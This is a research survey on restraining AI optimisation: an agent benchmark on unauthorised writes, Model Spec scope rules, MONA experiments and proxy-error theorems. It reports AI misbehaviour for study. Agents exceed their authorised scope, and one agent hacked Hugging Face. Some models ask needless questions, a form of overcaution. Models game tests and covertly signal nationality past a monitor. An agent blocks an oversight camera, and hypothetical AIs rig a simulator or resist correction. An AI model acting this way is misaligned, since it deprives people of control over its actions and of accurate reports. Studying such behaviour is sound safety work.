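| GPT-5.4 | 88.1 | 7.5 | 26.7 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5 | 89.0 | 11.9 | 28.9 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0 | 12.4 | 37.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5 | 12.4 | 40.0 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 13.4 | 31.1 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5 | 17.4 | 33.3 | 6.0 |
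| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.6 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0 | 18.9 | 48.9 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6 | 23.9 | 62.2 | 10.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5 | 25.9 | 60.0 | 14.4 |

Overall, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised write. The software running the tests stopped every agent after 16 steps, but this did little to prevent such mistakes, because sending the wrong email takes only one step. The models were also instructed to ask a question if the request was ambiguous. This instruction addressed the right problem, but the models still wrote before asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs.

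The researchers report that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised write, but the figure was 4.1% when the request was clear. The overall figure is higher because of the ambiguous tasks, which account for 192 of the 252 successful runs with an unauthorised write. These tasks have no goal to check, so the benchmark counts every run on them as successful.

A model's ability to finish tasks is a poor predictor of how well it respects these limits. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met almost the same share of goals, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes about three times as often. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest, perhaps partly because it was more hesitant. On 17.3% of the clear tasks, it changed nothing and ended with a needless question, compared with 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

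Agents made at least one unauthorised write in 21% to 22% of runs when the item to be changed had close links to others, such as one meeting in a recurring series or an email with a related ticket. In other cases, they did so in 9% to 11% of runs.

Three volunteers checked 106 of the possible writes without seeing the program's verdicts. A majority reached a clear decision on 78 of them and agreed with the program on 72. In the other six, the program had flagged a write that the majority would have allowed. The benchmark therefore seems somewhat stricter than most people, and there may be no agreed answer for the 28 writes without a clear majority.

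The results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI began rolling out a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026 (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Each model had only one attempt at each task, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

The researchers then tried stricter instructions with three of the models on 115 of the harder tasks. They told the models to stop and ask before writing to anyone outside the workspace or to anything the user had not named. Runs with unauthorised writes fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of goals met fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. With GPT-5.4, unauthorised writes fell from 18.3% of runs to 5.2%, and goals met fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. The researchers also tried telling the models to list their planned writes before making any. This reduced performance less, but the fall in unauthorised writes was statistically significant for only one of the three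 models.

Software could enforce the same rule by holding back each write until a person approves it. This would work even if the model ignored its instructions, but it would depend on people reading the requests. OpenAI warns that frequent requests to confirm trivial actions can train users to approve everything automatically.

### Developers' rules for agents

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires an agent and its user to share an understanding of the agent's "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form with fields for the permitted tools, latest finishing time and maximum cost. Every scope must also have a shutdown timer. When the timer expires, the agent must do nothing until someone confirms a new scope.

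In one example, a user asks a model to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and asks the user to confirm both. A payment system could enforce the budget and a clock could enforce the deadline, but no simple program could enforce the accompanying rule that each action should be proportionate to the task.

OpenAI also tells models to stay within the scope even when going beyond it seems to serve the user's interest. Any helper an agent uses must work under the same scope and obey the same orders to stop. This forbids an agent from getting around its limits by delegating, as the robots in Armstrong's examples did, but the rule still works only if the model obeys it.

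The rules on side effects cover how easily an action can be reversed, which a count of actions doesn't measure. If a user asks an agent to delete old promotional emails, OpenAI wants it to suggest archiving them instead, so that the user can recover any it removes by mistake. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that models should weigh such considerations against finishing the task quickly and well, and that no mechanical rule determines the right balance.

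OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version gives clearer guidance on authorisation and makes controlling side effects a user-level principle. Users can override such a principle with an explicit instruction, but they could not override the previous root-level rule. Zvi Mowshowitz regrets the change in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, but adds that, according to Anthropic's Claude Opus model, it made no practical difference given what users could already do.

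He also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Outside software can enforce a rule such as a maximum cost more easily than a trait of character. Good character, if training produces it, might help more in situations that no rule covers.

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target that its models do not fully meet, because training can lag behind changes to the document, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and cannot cover every situation. A model may also behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. The company treats monitoring and enforcement as separate layers of protection.

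In 2026, an agent went far beyond its authorised scope. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* cites OpenAI's disclosure that the autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

### Penalising computing time

Designers could also try to give an AI a reason to limit itself. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* (2015), an essay on LessWrong, proposes an AI that tries to use as little computing time as possible. In the essay's example, the AI plans how to collect 10,080 paperclips. A separate system predicts each plan's chance of success, and the AI tries to find a plan as quickly as it can that has a 90% chance.

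The proposed AI stops once it is 90% certain instead of trying endlessly to become more certain, and it improves its own abilities only if doing so saves more time than it takes. Designers would not need to know in advance how much computing the task requires. With a fixed cap on computing, they might have to run the AI repeatedly, raising the cap each time until it succeeded.

One reader objected that the quickest plan to find might not be the safest. The essay's author replied that a weaker intelligence could also have found any plan that takes little computing to find, and that people do not expect weak intelligences to take over the world. Limiting computing therefore makes elaborate schemes less likely, but a weak intelligence can still think of deleting a database. Time is also an unreliable measure of ability, since a more efficient AI can do more in the same time.

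The essay raises another problem. The AI might offer as its plan a copy of its own program without the time penalty. It could find this plan quickly, and the copy would then do the difficult work. The essay suggests also penalising long plans and keeping the AI from seeing its own code. Readers also doubted that the system predicting each plan's success would be safe, since it would have unlimited computing power and might seek still more to improve its predictions.

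### Shortening the planning horizon

Developers can instead limit how far into the future training rewards an agent for planning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step becomes more likely if it leads to high rewards later. An agent can therefore learn to use its early steps to interfere with how people will judge its later ones. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) to remove this incentive. In the simplest version, the two methods train each step to maximise

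- Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps
- MONA: reward for this step + an overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how much the step will help later. An agent can still learn long plans from it, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer. The later consequences of a step do not affect the training signal for that step.

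In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them, but nothing for making the tests thorough. Suppose, for illustration, that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and that the model's code earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 0.9 either way, so the model has no incentive to make them easier.

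Ordinary training produced trivial tests. The model's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. The model was already too good at these problems to improve much, so Farquhar and colleagues had to tell it at the start to act as a bad programmer. They think this instruction affected what it learned.

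In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while whether income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

With ordinary training, the model learned to covertly signal an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary presented her finances favourably when the application described her as Welsh, but stressed how little money she had left when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English. The monitor did not detect this, and the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. The MONA model scored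 about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

The third experiment used a small grid world in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the task after one box, but the agent could block the camera with another box and then collect two rewards. An agent trained with MONA did not do this. Lengthening the horizon, which is how far into the future training counts rewards, made the agent more likely to block the camera. However, if the overseer's predictions were inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task. Even with very inaccurate predictions, at some horizons the agent finished the task without blocking the camera.

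The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. In a variant of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and the result served as the approval. The model learned to pass the nationality to the copy through its tone, and the cheating returned. An overseer who judges only whether a step looks sensible avoids this, but may reject a good step whose purpose is hard to see.

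Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this drawback with a game of Go in which AlphaGo played a brilliant move that experts at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because an overseer would not have approved it. In its safety agenda, DeepMind expects a broader loss from weaker optimisation in general, whereas MONA still lets an agent become very good at plans that people can follow. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct cheating by those systems.

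MONA also changes only what training encourages. A model might still plan further ahead because of something it learned earlier, and it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, either. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code that simply contained the expected answer to each test.

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step much smaller than one that could do unacceptable harm. They expect this to be difficult with very capable systems, because nobody knows how small the steps would have to be. If an agent can delete a production database with one command, even a single command is too large a step unless the overseer can judge it before the agent runs it.

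## How much a safe target must say about human values

Designers restrain an AI because its target is flawed, so a more accurate target should need less restraint. Several theorists have asked how accurate a target must be before an AI can safely maximise it. Safety depends heavily on whether the target is nearly right about everything the AI could do, or only about most of it.

### When a small error is harmless

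Suppose a proxy differs from the true score by at most ε for every policy the AI could follow. Write P for the proxy score and T for the true score. The AI chooses policy A, which has the highest proxy score, while policy B is truly the best. Then

T(A) ≥ P(A) − ε ≥ P(B) − ε ≥ T(B) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because A has the highest proxy score. Maximising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε. The loss can reach this limit. If B is worth 10 and A is worth 8, errors of one point can give both a proxy score of 9, and the AI may then pick A and lose two points.

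This bound holds however hard the AI optimises, so designers with such a proxy would not need a crude measure. But they can't check every policy. The company with the spam problem might test its proxy on 10,000 plans and find no error above ε, and then the AI might choose an untested one. A large error on one plan in a billion is enough to break the bound. The maximiser looks for the highest score, and a plan can score very high because the proxy overrates it.

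### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a target that omits some of the things people value. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a robot that keeps raising one must eventually lower another. The robot maximises a proxy that counts only some of the attributes.

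Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table follows the system from an invented starting point, assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

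| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of the process raises true utility, because revenue and engagement were scarce. After that, the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it further to raise the proxy.

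The system in the table ends only about two points below where it started, but omitting an attribute is ruinous when two conditions hold. The first is that any large enough change to the world leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, as happens when extra units of each attribute are worth less and less but still use up resources. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall very low. The robot will then push true utility below any given level, provided that the attribute can fall far enough, whatever optimisation method it uses.

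A smaller example shows how the conditions work. Suppose revenue and well-being both start at zero and cannot add up to more than zero. A shortage of either does damage equal to 2 to the power of minus its level, so each unit lost doubles that damage. The total damage starts at its minimum, 2. A robot that counts only revenue will push well-being down to its floor. If the floor is −1, the total damage rises to 2.5. If it is −10, the total rises to about 1,024. If it is −20, the robot gains 20 units of revenue and the total rises to about a million.

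Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that cannot change the omitted attributes. Its designers set the proxy equal to true utility with those attributes at their current levels. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, so over-optimisation cannot occur. An ideal impact penalty would achieve the same result.

The restriction can also remove all the benefit. In the recommendation example, diversity and well-being start at 7 each and use up 98 of the 100 units of resource. If they stay fixed, the combined total of revenue and engagement is already at its maximum, so true utility stays at 16, although 20 is possible. The robot would also have to know which attributes to leave alone, and nobody has a full list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably, even with the impact measures other researchers have proposed.

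People can do better by replacing the target as they go. Suppose they first ask the system to maximise revenue plus diversity, with the other two attributes fixed. Revenue and diversity share 50 units, so the best result is 5 each. People then ask for engagement plus well-being, which also reach 5 each. True utility is now 20, the best possible, after two rounds with targets that each included only two attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version for smooth problems with diminishing returns. In each round, people pair the attribute that currently gives the most utility per unit of resource with the one that gives the least. This requires people to know what matters most at the moment, and the robot must not stop them from changing its target.

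Cross and colleagues report that Neth (2026) found this model insightful but too narrow, because it considers only proxies that ignore some attributes. A proxy could respond to every attribute and still be simpler than people's real values, for instance by weighting them all equally.

### Being wrong about a few outcomes

Cross and colleagues model a group of researchers who train an AI, test whether its values are close enough to people's, and then let it optimise the world. They ask whether a disastrous AI could pass the test.

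An optimiser here is anything that turns a starting distribution over outcomes into a new one under pressure λ. The distribution stays the same when λ is zero. As λ grows, the average target score never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on outcomes that score close to the maximum. One example is the best policy under a KL penalty, whose exponential formula applies with λ equal to 1/β.

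A proxy is η-catastrophic if every optimiser eventually brings the average true value down to η or less in the limit, whatever the starting distribution, as long as it gives each outcome some chance. The proxy is called catastrophic if η is the lowest true value of any outcome.

The simplest version of the model has N outcomes. People and the AI each give every outcome a value from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best imaginable. The test guarantees that the two disagree on at most a share δ of the outcomes. Suppose people like some outcomes more than others but consider none perfect. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can then pass the test whenever δ is at least 1/N, which means whenever the test allows even one disagreement. To build the bad proxy, they copy the human values and change the worst outcome's value to 1.

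In their railway example, two trains approach a junction, and an AI controls a switch for each. People want both trains to go straight on. A turn slows a train down, and if both turn they crash.

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI is exactly right about three of the four outcomes, so it passes any test with a δ of 1/4 or more. Its error on the fourth is 1, the full length of the scale, so the 2ε bound gives no protection. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and an error of that size on one of them would be enough to make the bound useless.

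The theorem describes only the limit. The next table applies the exponential formula to the railway for several values of λ, using two starting distributions. In the first, all four outcomes are equally likely. In the second, the crash has a probability of 0.1% and the other three outcomes have 33.3% each, as they might under a base policy learned from competent signallers.

| λ | Average true value, even start | Average true value, crash rare at start | Chance of a crash, crash rare at start |
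|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 99% |

The proxy is catastrophic in both cases. But when crashes are rare at the start, moderate pressure considerably improves the average result, although it makes a crash seven times as likely.

The test can be looser if people regard some outcomes as perfect. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 outcomes are perfect and the human values take at least three levels. A catastrophic proxy must then be wrong about at least 201 outcomes, so a test with a δ of 20% would exclude it. This guarantee is limited because it depends on the strict definition, which requires every optimiser to end badly. A proxy with one error could give the worst outcome a value of 1, the same as the 200 perfect ones. Some optimisers would then choose a perfect outcome and others the worst.

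### Worlds that vary continuously

Real situations can differ by tiny amounts, so Cross and colleagues also describe the world by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. For a state drawn at random, the chance that the AI's values differ from people's by more than a tolerance α must be below δ. However small α and δ are, some catastrophic proxy meets this condition. The proof constructs one roughly as follows.

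1. Copy the human values and lower the highest ones slightly, by less than α, so that no state reaches 1.
2. Find a state that people value at 0, and add a spike there that rises to 1.
3. Make the spike so thin that the random tests hit it with a probability below δ.

A strong enough optimiser will find the top of the spike, which is the worst state in the world. Cross and colleagues admit that this proxy is not very natural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well.

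One reason to share their optimism is that a trained system's errors may change gradually from one state to the next, which would rule out very thin spikes. This is much less reassuring in a world with many dimensions. Suppose the error is 1 at some state and shrinks by at most 0.5 when no coordinate moves by more than 0.05. With one coordinate, the error is at least 0.5 over a tenth of the line, and random tests would soon find it. With ten coordinates, the region guaranteed to have an error that large fills only one ten-billionth of the space.

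### Caring about everything in the wrong proportions

Cross and colleagues take up Neth's suggestion in a third version of the model. The AI now cares about every attribute people care about and wants more of each, but may trade them off at different rates from people. Such an AI will at least avoid waste by moving towards the frontier, the set of states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another.

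The AI could end up anywhere on that frontier. For any point on it, Cross and colleagues construct a proxy of this kind that prefers that point to every other possible state. An η-catastrophic proxy therefore exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. In their example, an AI that runs a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it might still buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

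The loss depends on how wrong the AI's relative weights are. Suppose people value satisfaction twice as much as meals, and the squares of the two can add up to at most 100. The best possible value is about 22.4. If the AI instead values meals twice as much as satisfaction, it reaches a state with a value of about 17.9, a loss of one fifth. If it cares almost entirely about meals, the value is about 10, a loss of more than half. A complete list of attributes therefore limits the damage in this example, since the worst possible state, with no meals and no satisfaction, is not on the frontier. Cross and colleagues show that the worst state can lie on the frontier, but only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape.

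To estimate how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy, Cross and colleagues would need a probability distribution over the values that training might instil. One natural choice is to assign higher probability to simpler values, but the simplicity of a set of values depends on the language used to describe it.

Errors can do harm even if none of them falls on the worst outcome. Suppose there are a million outcomes, the best is worth 0.9, and the AI assigns wrong values to ten chosen at random. If each wrong value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A maximiser would then pick one of the ten, which is in effect a random outcome, so the harm depends on how bad random outcomes are.

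### Counting the bits

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concerns settings in which random outcomes are terrible but random actions are fairly safe. In its example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies on the floor. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary score would do all it could to reach the highest-scoring states, which might look nothing like the world people know. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its average true value falls below a threshold set between the average for random outcomes and the average for random actions.

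It then asks how much information about people's values a target must contain to stay above that threshold. A message of k bits can carry at most k bits of information, so a million yes-or-no answers to fixed questions carry at most a million. The theorem applies to an AI that knows how the world works and maximises a target based only on outcomes, which its designers fixed beforehand. It gives the lower bound

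bits needed ≥ (1/a) × D(v‖b)

Here v is the threshold, on a scale where 1 is the best possible value. The letter b stands for the average true value that an AI would reach by maximising an arbitrary target, plus half the standard deviation of that value. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities v and b:

D(v‖b) = v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))

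When arbitrary targets nearly always lead to bad results, designers have to supply a lot of information about human values to single out a good one.

The other factor depends on a, which measures how attainable outcomes are. For each outcome, the paper takes the highest probability with which a capable AI could bring it about in each way the world might be, then averages these probabilities. The largest average is a. A single safe outcome named by designers would probably turn out to be impossible, so the target needs a list of alternatives. If each outcome has a one in a thousand chance of being attainable, the AI has to go through about 1,000 safe outcomes, on average, to find one it can reach.

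A toy version of the model shows why the two factors multiply. In it, each outcome is safe with probability b, independently of the others, and v is the required probability of ending in a safe outcome.

1. Sort the outcomes at random into 1/a groups. The world makes one of these groups attainable and rules out the rest, and the designers do not know which.
2. Whichever group it is, the AI will choose the outcome in it with the highest proxy score.
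3. If the proxy contained no information about people's values, that outcome would be safe with probability b. To raise the probability to v, the proxy must contain at least D(v‖b) bits about that group.
4. Information about one group reveals nothing about another, so the proxy needs this much for each of the 1/a groups. Doing well in some groups and badly in others does not reduce the total.

The table gives the bound when v is 0.5.

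| b | D(v‖b) in bits | Bound if a is 1 in 1,000 | Bound if a is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 740 bits | 740 million bits |
| 0.001 | 4.0 | 4,000 bits | 4 billion bits |
| 0.000001 | 9.0 | 9,000 bits | 9 billion bits |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 499 | 499,000 bits | 499 billion bits |

The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as before. If it acts at random, it will almost never get a code change accepted. Now suppose it maximises a score based on the number of outages and the results of regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to prevent these shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The grid now has fewer outages but is at serious risk of a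 catastrophic blackout. Designers could forbid this trick once they knew about it, but they could not list every such trick in advance.

An outcome in this example is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. The paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe target might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would be impossible to specify.

This estimate seems too high. D measures how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description requires. If b is 0.001, D is only 4 bits, however long the full description is. For D to reach a terabyte, b would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. With b at 0.001 and a at one in a billion, the bound is 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. Large language models learn from far more text than that, and much of it contains information about what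 people value. The bound is only a minimum, so a target with enough bits could still be unsafe.

### What the bound assumes

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, an AI that learned that a blackout on Monday is bad would learn nothing about whether a blackout on Tuesday is bad. Real values have a lot of structure, and trained systems routinely exploit it.

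The paper therefore offers a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent. The bound keeps its form, except that *a* now measures how attainable the most attainable group is. The paper argues that this may change little, because if similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no easier to reach than a single member of it.

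That argument is doubtful for groups based on what people care about. The outcomes in which the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt differ in countless details, and an AI that cannot reach one of them can often reach another. If it could reach at least one group in nine worlds out of ten, 1/a would be about 1.1, and if b were 0.001, the bound would be between 4 and 5 bits. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against targets that list good outcomes one by one, but a much weaker one against targets that capture general patterns, although these can still be wrong in the rare cases that Cross and colleagues describe.

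The theorem also assumes that what people value is unrelated to what is attainable. In practice, people form many of their preferences around things they can have. A designer who knows this could concentrate on likely outcomes and need fewer bits.

### A little pressure can help

A target that contains too little information can still be useful if the AI does not optimise it fully. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a result called Goldilocks' law. The AI starts with a uniform distribution over the best policies it could choose without any information about the world or people's values. It then maximises λ times the average proxy score, minus the KL divergence from this starting distribution. As long as the starting policies sometimes differ in true value, there is some proxy the designers could specify, however few bits they may use, and some λ above zero for which the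 AI does better on average than it did at the start.

The proof builds the proxy from the true reward:

proxy = κ × true reward + random noise

A small κ leaves so much noise that the proxy contains very little information. When λ is zero, the AI performs exactly as it did at the start. As λ begins to rise, the average true value changes at a rate of

κ × the variance of true value among the starting policies

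This rate is positive, so a small enough λ must improve the result.

The theorem doesn't specify how large the improvement is, and it can be too small to notice. For example, if the true values of the starting policies have a standard deviation of 0.2 and κ is 0.01, the rate is 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004, so raising λ to 0.1 improves the average by about 0.00004.

The result also doesn't show how to find a suitable proxy or λ. The proof makes the proxy by adding noise to the true reward, which designers don't have. That noise is independent of the true reward, whereas a real reward model may overrate exactly the replies that are bad. With an unsuitable proxy, even the slightest optimisation pressure can do harm.

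More generally, the first effect of pressure depends on the covariance between the proxy and the true value under the starting distribution, or how far they tend to rise and fall together. In the railway example, the covariance is −0.01 when all four outcomes are equally likely at the start, so any increase in λ lowers the average true value from the outset. When the crash is rare at the start, the covariance is about 0.04, and light pressure helps. Designers can estimate the covariance from a sample of ordinary behaviour if people can judge the true value of each case. But the estimate shows only whether the first increase in pressure is an improvement. When the crash is rare at the start, the average true value peaks at about 0.88 with λ near 17, and designers could not locate that peak from the covariance.

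### Setting a limit in advance

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation because they cannot tell beforehand where it will break down. Developers train these systems to satisfy human preferences across a wide range of tasks.

Maier and colleagues begin with two gaps between what developers want and what they get. The training objective leaves out part of what developers want, and the trained model does not fully satisfy even that objective. The model may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour, its training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best available settings. For example, a model that learned to recognise insects from photographs taken among leaves may fail when the background changes. Maier and colleagues think researchers too often assume that a trained model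 pursues the objective it was trained on.

Maier and colleagues cite proofs that strong optimisation pressure can do harm when the proxy's errors have a thicker tail than the true goal. Developers cannot check whether the errors do have a thicker tail, because they would have to measure the true goal at its extremes, and nobody can write that goal down.

Experimenters have found the peak for small language models by optimising past it and watching a separate judge's score fall. Maier and colleagues consider this too dangerous for highly capable agents, which may resist correction once past the peak. They therefore want developers to stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or to limit the model's capacity so that it cannot improve beyond a certain point.

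Developers who do not know the breaking point cannot tell how large the margin is. Maier and colleagues argue for a limit but give no formula for setting it. They call harmful over-optimisation a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but the proofs they cite cover only particular families of distributions. If the errors are milder, an early limit gives up useful improvements with no benefit in return. Stopping training early also does not limit how hard a finished model searches for a plan when someone gives it more computing time.

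A quantilizer's limit avoids part of this difficulty. Designers can choose q based on the risk they will accept and an estimate of how often ordinary behaviour causes a catastrophe, without knowing where the proxy fails. The target can contain less information about human values because the base policy already reflects them.

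## Using crude measures together with value learning

Designers can both limit an AI and teach it what people want, and researchers have suggested three ways to divide the work between the two approaches.

One way to combine crude measures with value learning is to keep a limit in place while the AI is still learning. The company with the spam problem might correct its filter's objective every week, and penalise the filter for irreversible changes so that the company can undo any mistake the filter makes between corrections.

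A limit can also cover what a learned objective leaves out. Lindner and colleagues divide the ideal reward into one part for the task and another for how to behave in the world generally. Designers think hard about the task because it is their reason for building the system. The second part is easier to get wrong because it has to cover everything else that could happen. A penalty on change is a rough substitute for that second part.

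Another option is to give a limited AI only bounded tasks until people have a fuller solution. Naiff and Goel describe a test case from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. An AI that managed this would have abilities far beyond present technology and would have used them only for the task. People could then ask it to help with harder problems, such as how to give an AI human values.

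### An objective that arrives late

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) mathematically models an AI that acts while it waits for better instructions. A human knows the true reward function, but the AI has only a prior, a probability distribution over possible reward functions. At a random time the human reveals the true one, and from then on the AI pursues it as well as it can. The problem is what the AI should do before then. A taxi driver without a passenger is in a similar position, and does well to wait near many likely customers.

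The AI's expected total reward is the sum of what it collects before the reveal and what it can still achieve afterwards, both averaged over the prior. Suppose the reveal has the same probability p at every step. Turner and colleagues prove that the AI should then act as if each state s gave the reward

(1 − p) × average reward in s + p × average attainable utility from s

with future rewards discounted a little more heavily than before. This turns a problem with hidden information, which is generally very hard to solve, into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

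A side-effect penalty follows in two steps. Divide the expression by 1 − p, then subtract a term for what the AI could have achieved from a baseline state at the same moment:

average reward in s − p/(1 − p) × (average attainable utility from the baseline − average attainable utility from s)

Neither step changes which behaviour is best, because the division rescales every score equally and the baseline term depends only on the time, not on what the AI does. The result has the same form as the penalties in earlier sections, with p/(1 − p) as the weight μ. This gives the weight a meaning, since it is higher if designers expect to correct the AI sooner.

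Suppose a robot can save time worth 0.5 points by breaking a vase. If the true objective turns out to require the vase, the robot will lose 20 points when that objective arrives. Each step's reward counts 1% less than the previous step's. The table gives the expected loss from breaking the vase.

| Average wait for the true objective | 10% chance that it needs the vase | 2% chance that it needs the vase |
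|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.82 | 0.36 |
| 100 steps | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The robot should spare the vase when the cost is above 0.5, which happens in only two of the six cases. The designers therefore have to give enough weight to objectives that need a vase.

A prior with no information about values would not work. If the prior treats every state alike, every state has the same average reward, so the robot has no reason to cross the room and should just keep its options open. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the prior is hard to specify. They suspect, but have not proved, that existing side-effect methods work because they produce behaviour that suits many different priors.

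Their formula also differs from attainable utility preservation (AUP) in that it rewards an agent for becoming more able, while AUP penalises this. In the model, greater ability can only help, because the human always reveals the objective and the AI always adopts it. Turner and colleagues warn that a real AI might use its power to prevent the correction, but their model does not include that possibility.

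Researchers tested AUP in two of the small grid worlds from earlier work, giving the agent its true objective after ten steps. Over 1,000 random objectives, AUP did better than an agent with no penalty 78% of the time in the world with a crate, but only 49% of the time in the world with a pedestrian. The researchers could not explain the difference.

They also tried an objective that penalised the side effect, and AUP scored 472 points higher than the other agent in the crate world and 495 higher in the pedestrian world. When they reversed the objective, so that the side effect was desirable, AUP scored only 2 points lower in the crate world and 20 lower in the pedestrian world. An agent that has kept the crate out of the corner can still push it there later.

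A variant of AUP that penalised gains in average ability and rewarded losses behaved exactly like the original in both test worlds. The variant's penalty has the opposite sign to the one in the theory, so these worlds seem too simple to show how a measure should treat gains in ability.

### Preserving the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues had already worked out a similar method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). Their agent gets an extra reward for being able to do whatever task might come next. Every state of the world is equally likely to be the goal of that task, and a goal n steps away is worth γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. Turner and colleagues describe this as roughly a special case of their own model.

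On its own, the extra reward makes the agent interfere. In the sushi restaurant, it takes the dish before the customer can eat it, because an uneaten dish keeps more future tasks possible. Krakovna and colleagues analyse a simple world with two states, which could represent the dish before and after it is eaten. With a γ of 0.99, the agent prefers to stop the customer unless the next task is at least 100 times as likely to need the dish eaten as uneaten.

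In the proposed solution, the agent imagines a reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. For each possible future task, both agents head for the goal, and the real agent gets its reward only when both have arrived. The table shows the reward for one task when γ is 0.9.

| Steps the agent needs | Steps the reference agent needs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
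| 5 | 5 | 0.59 |
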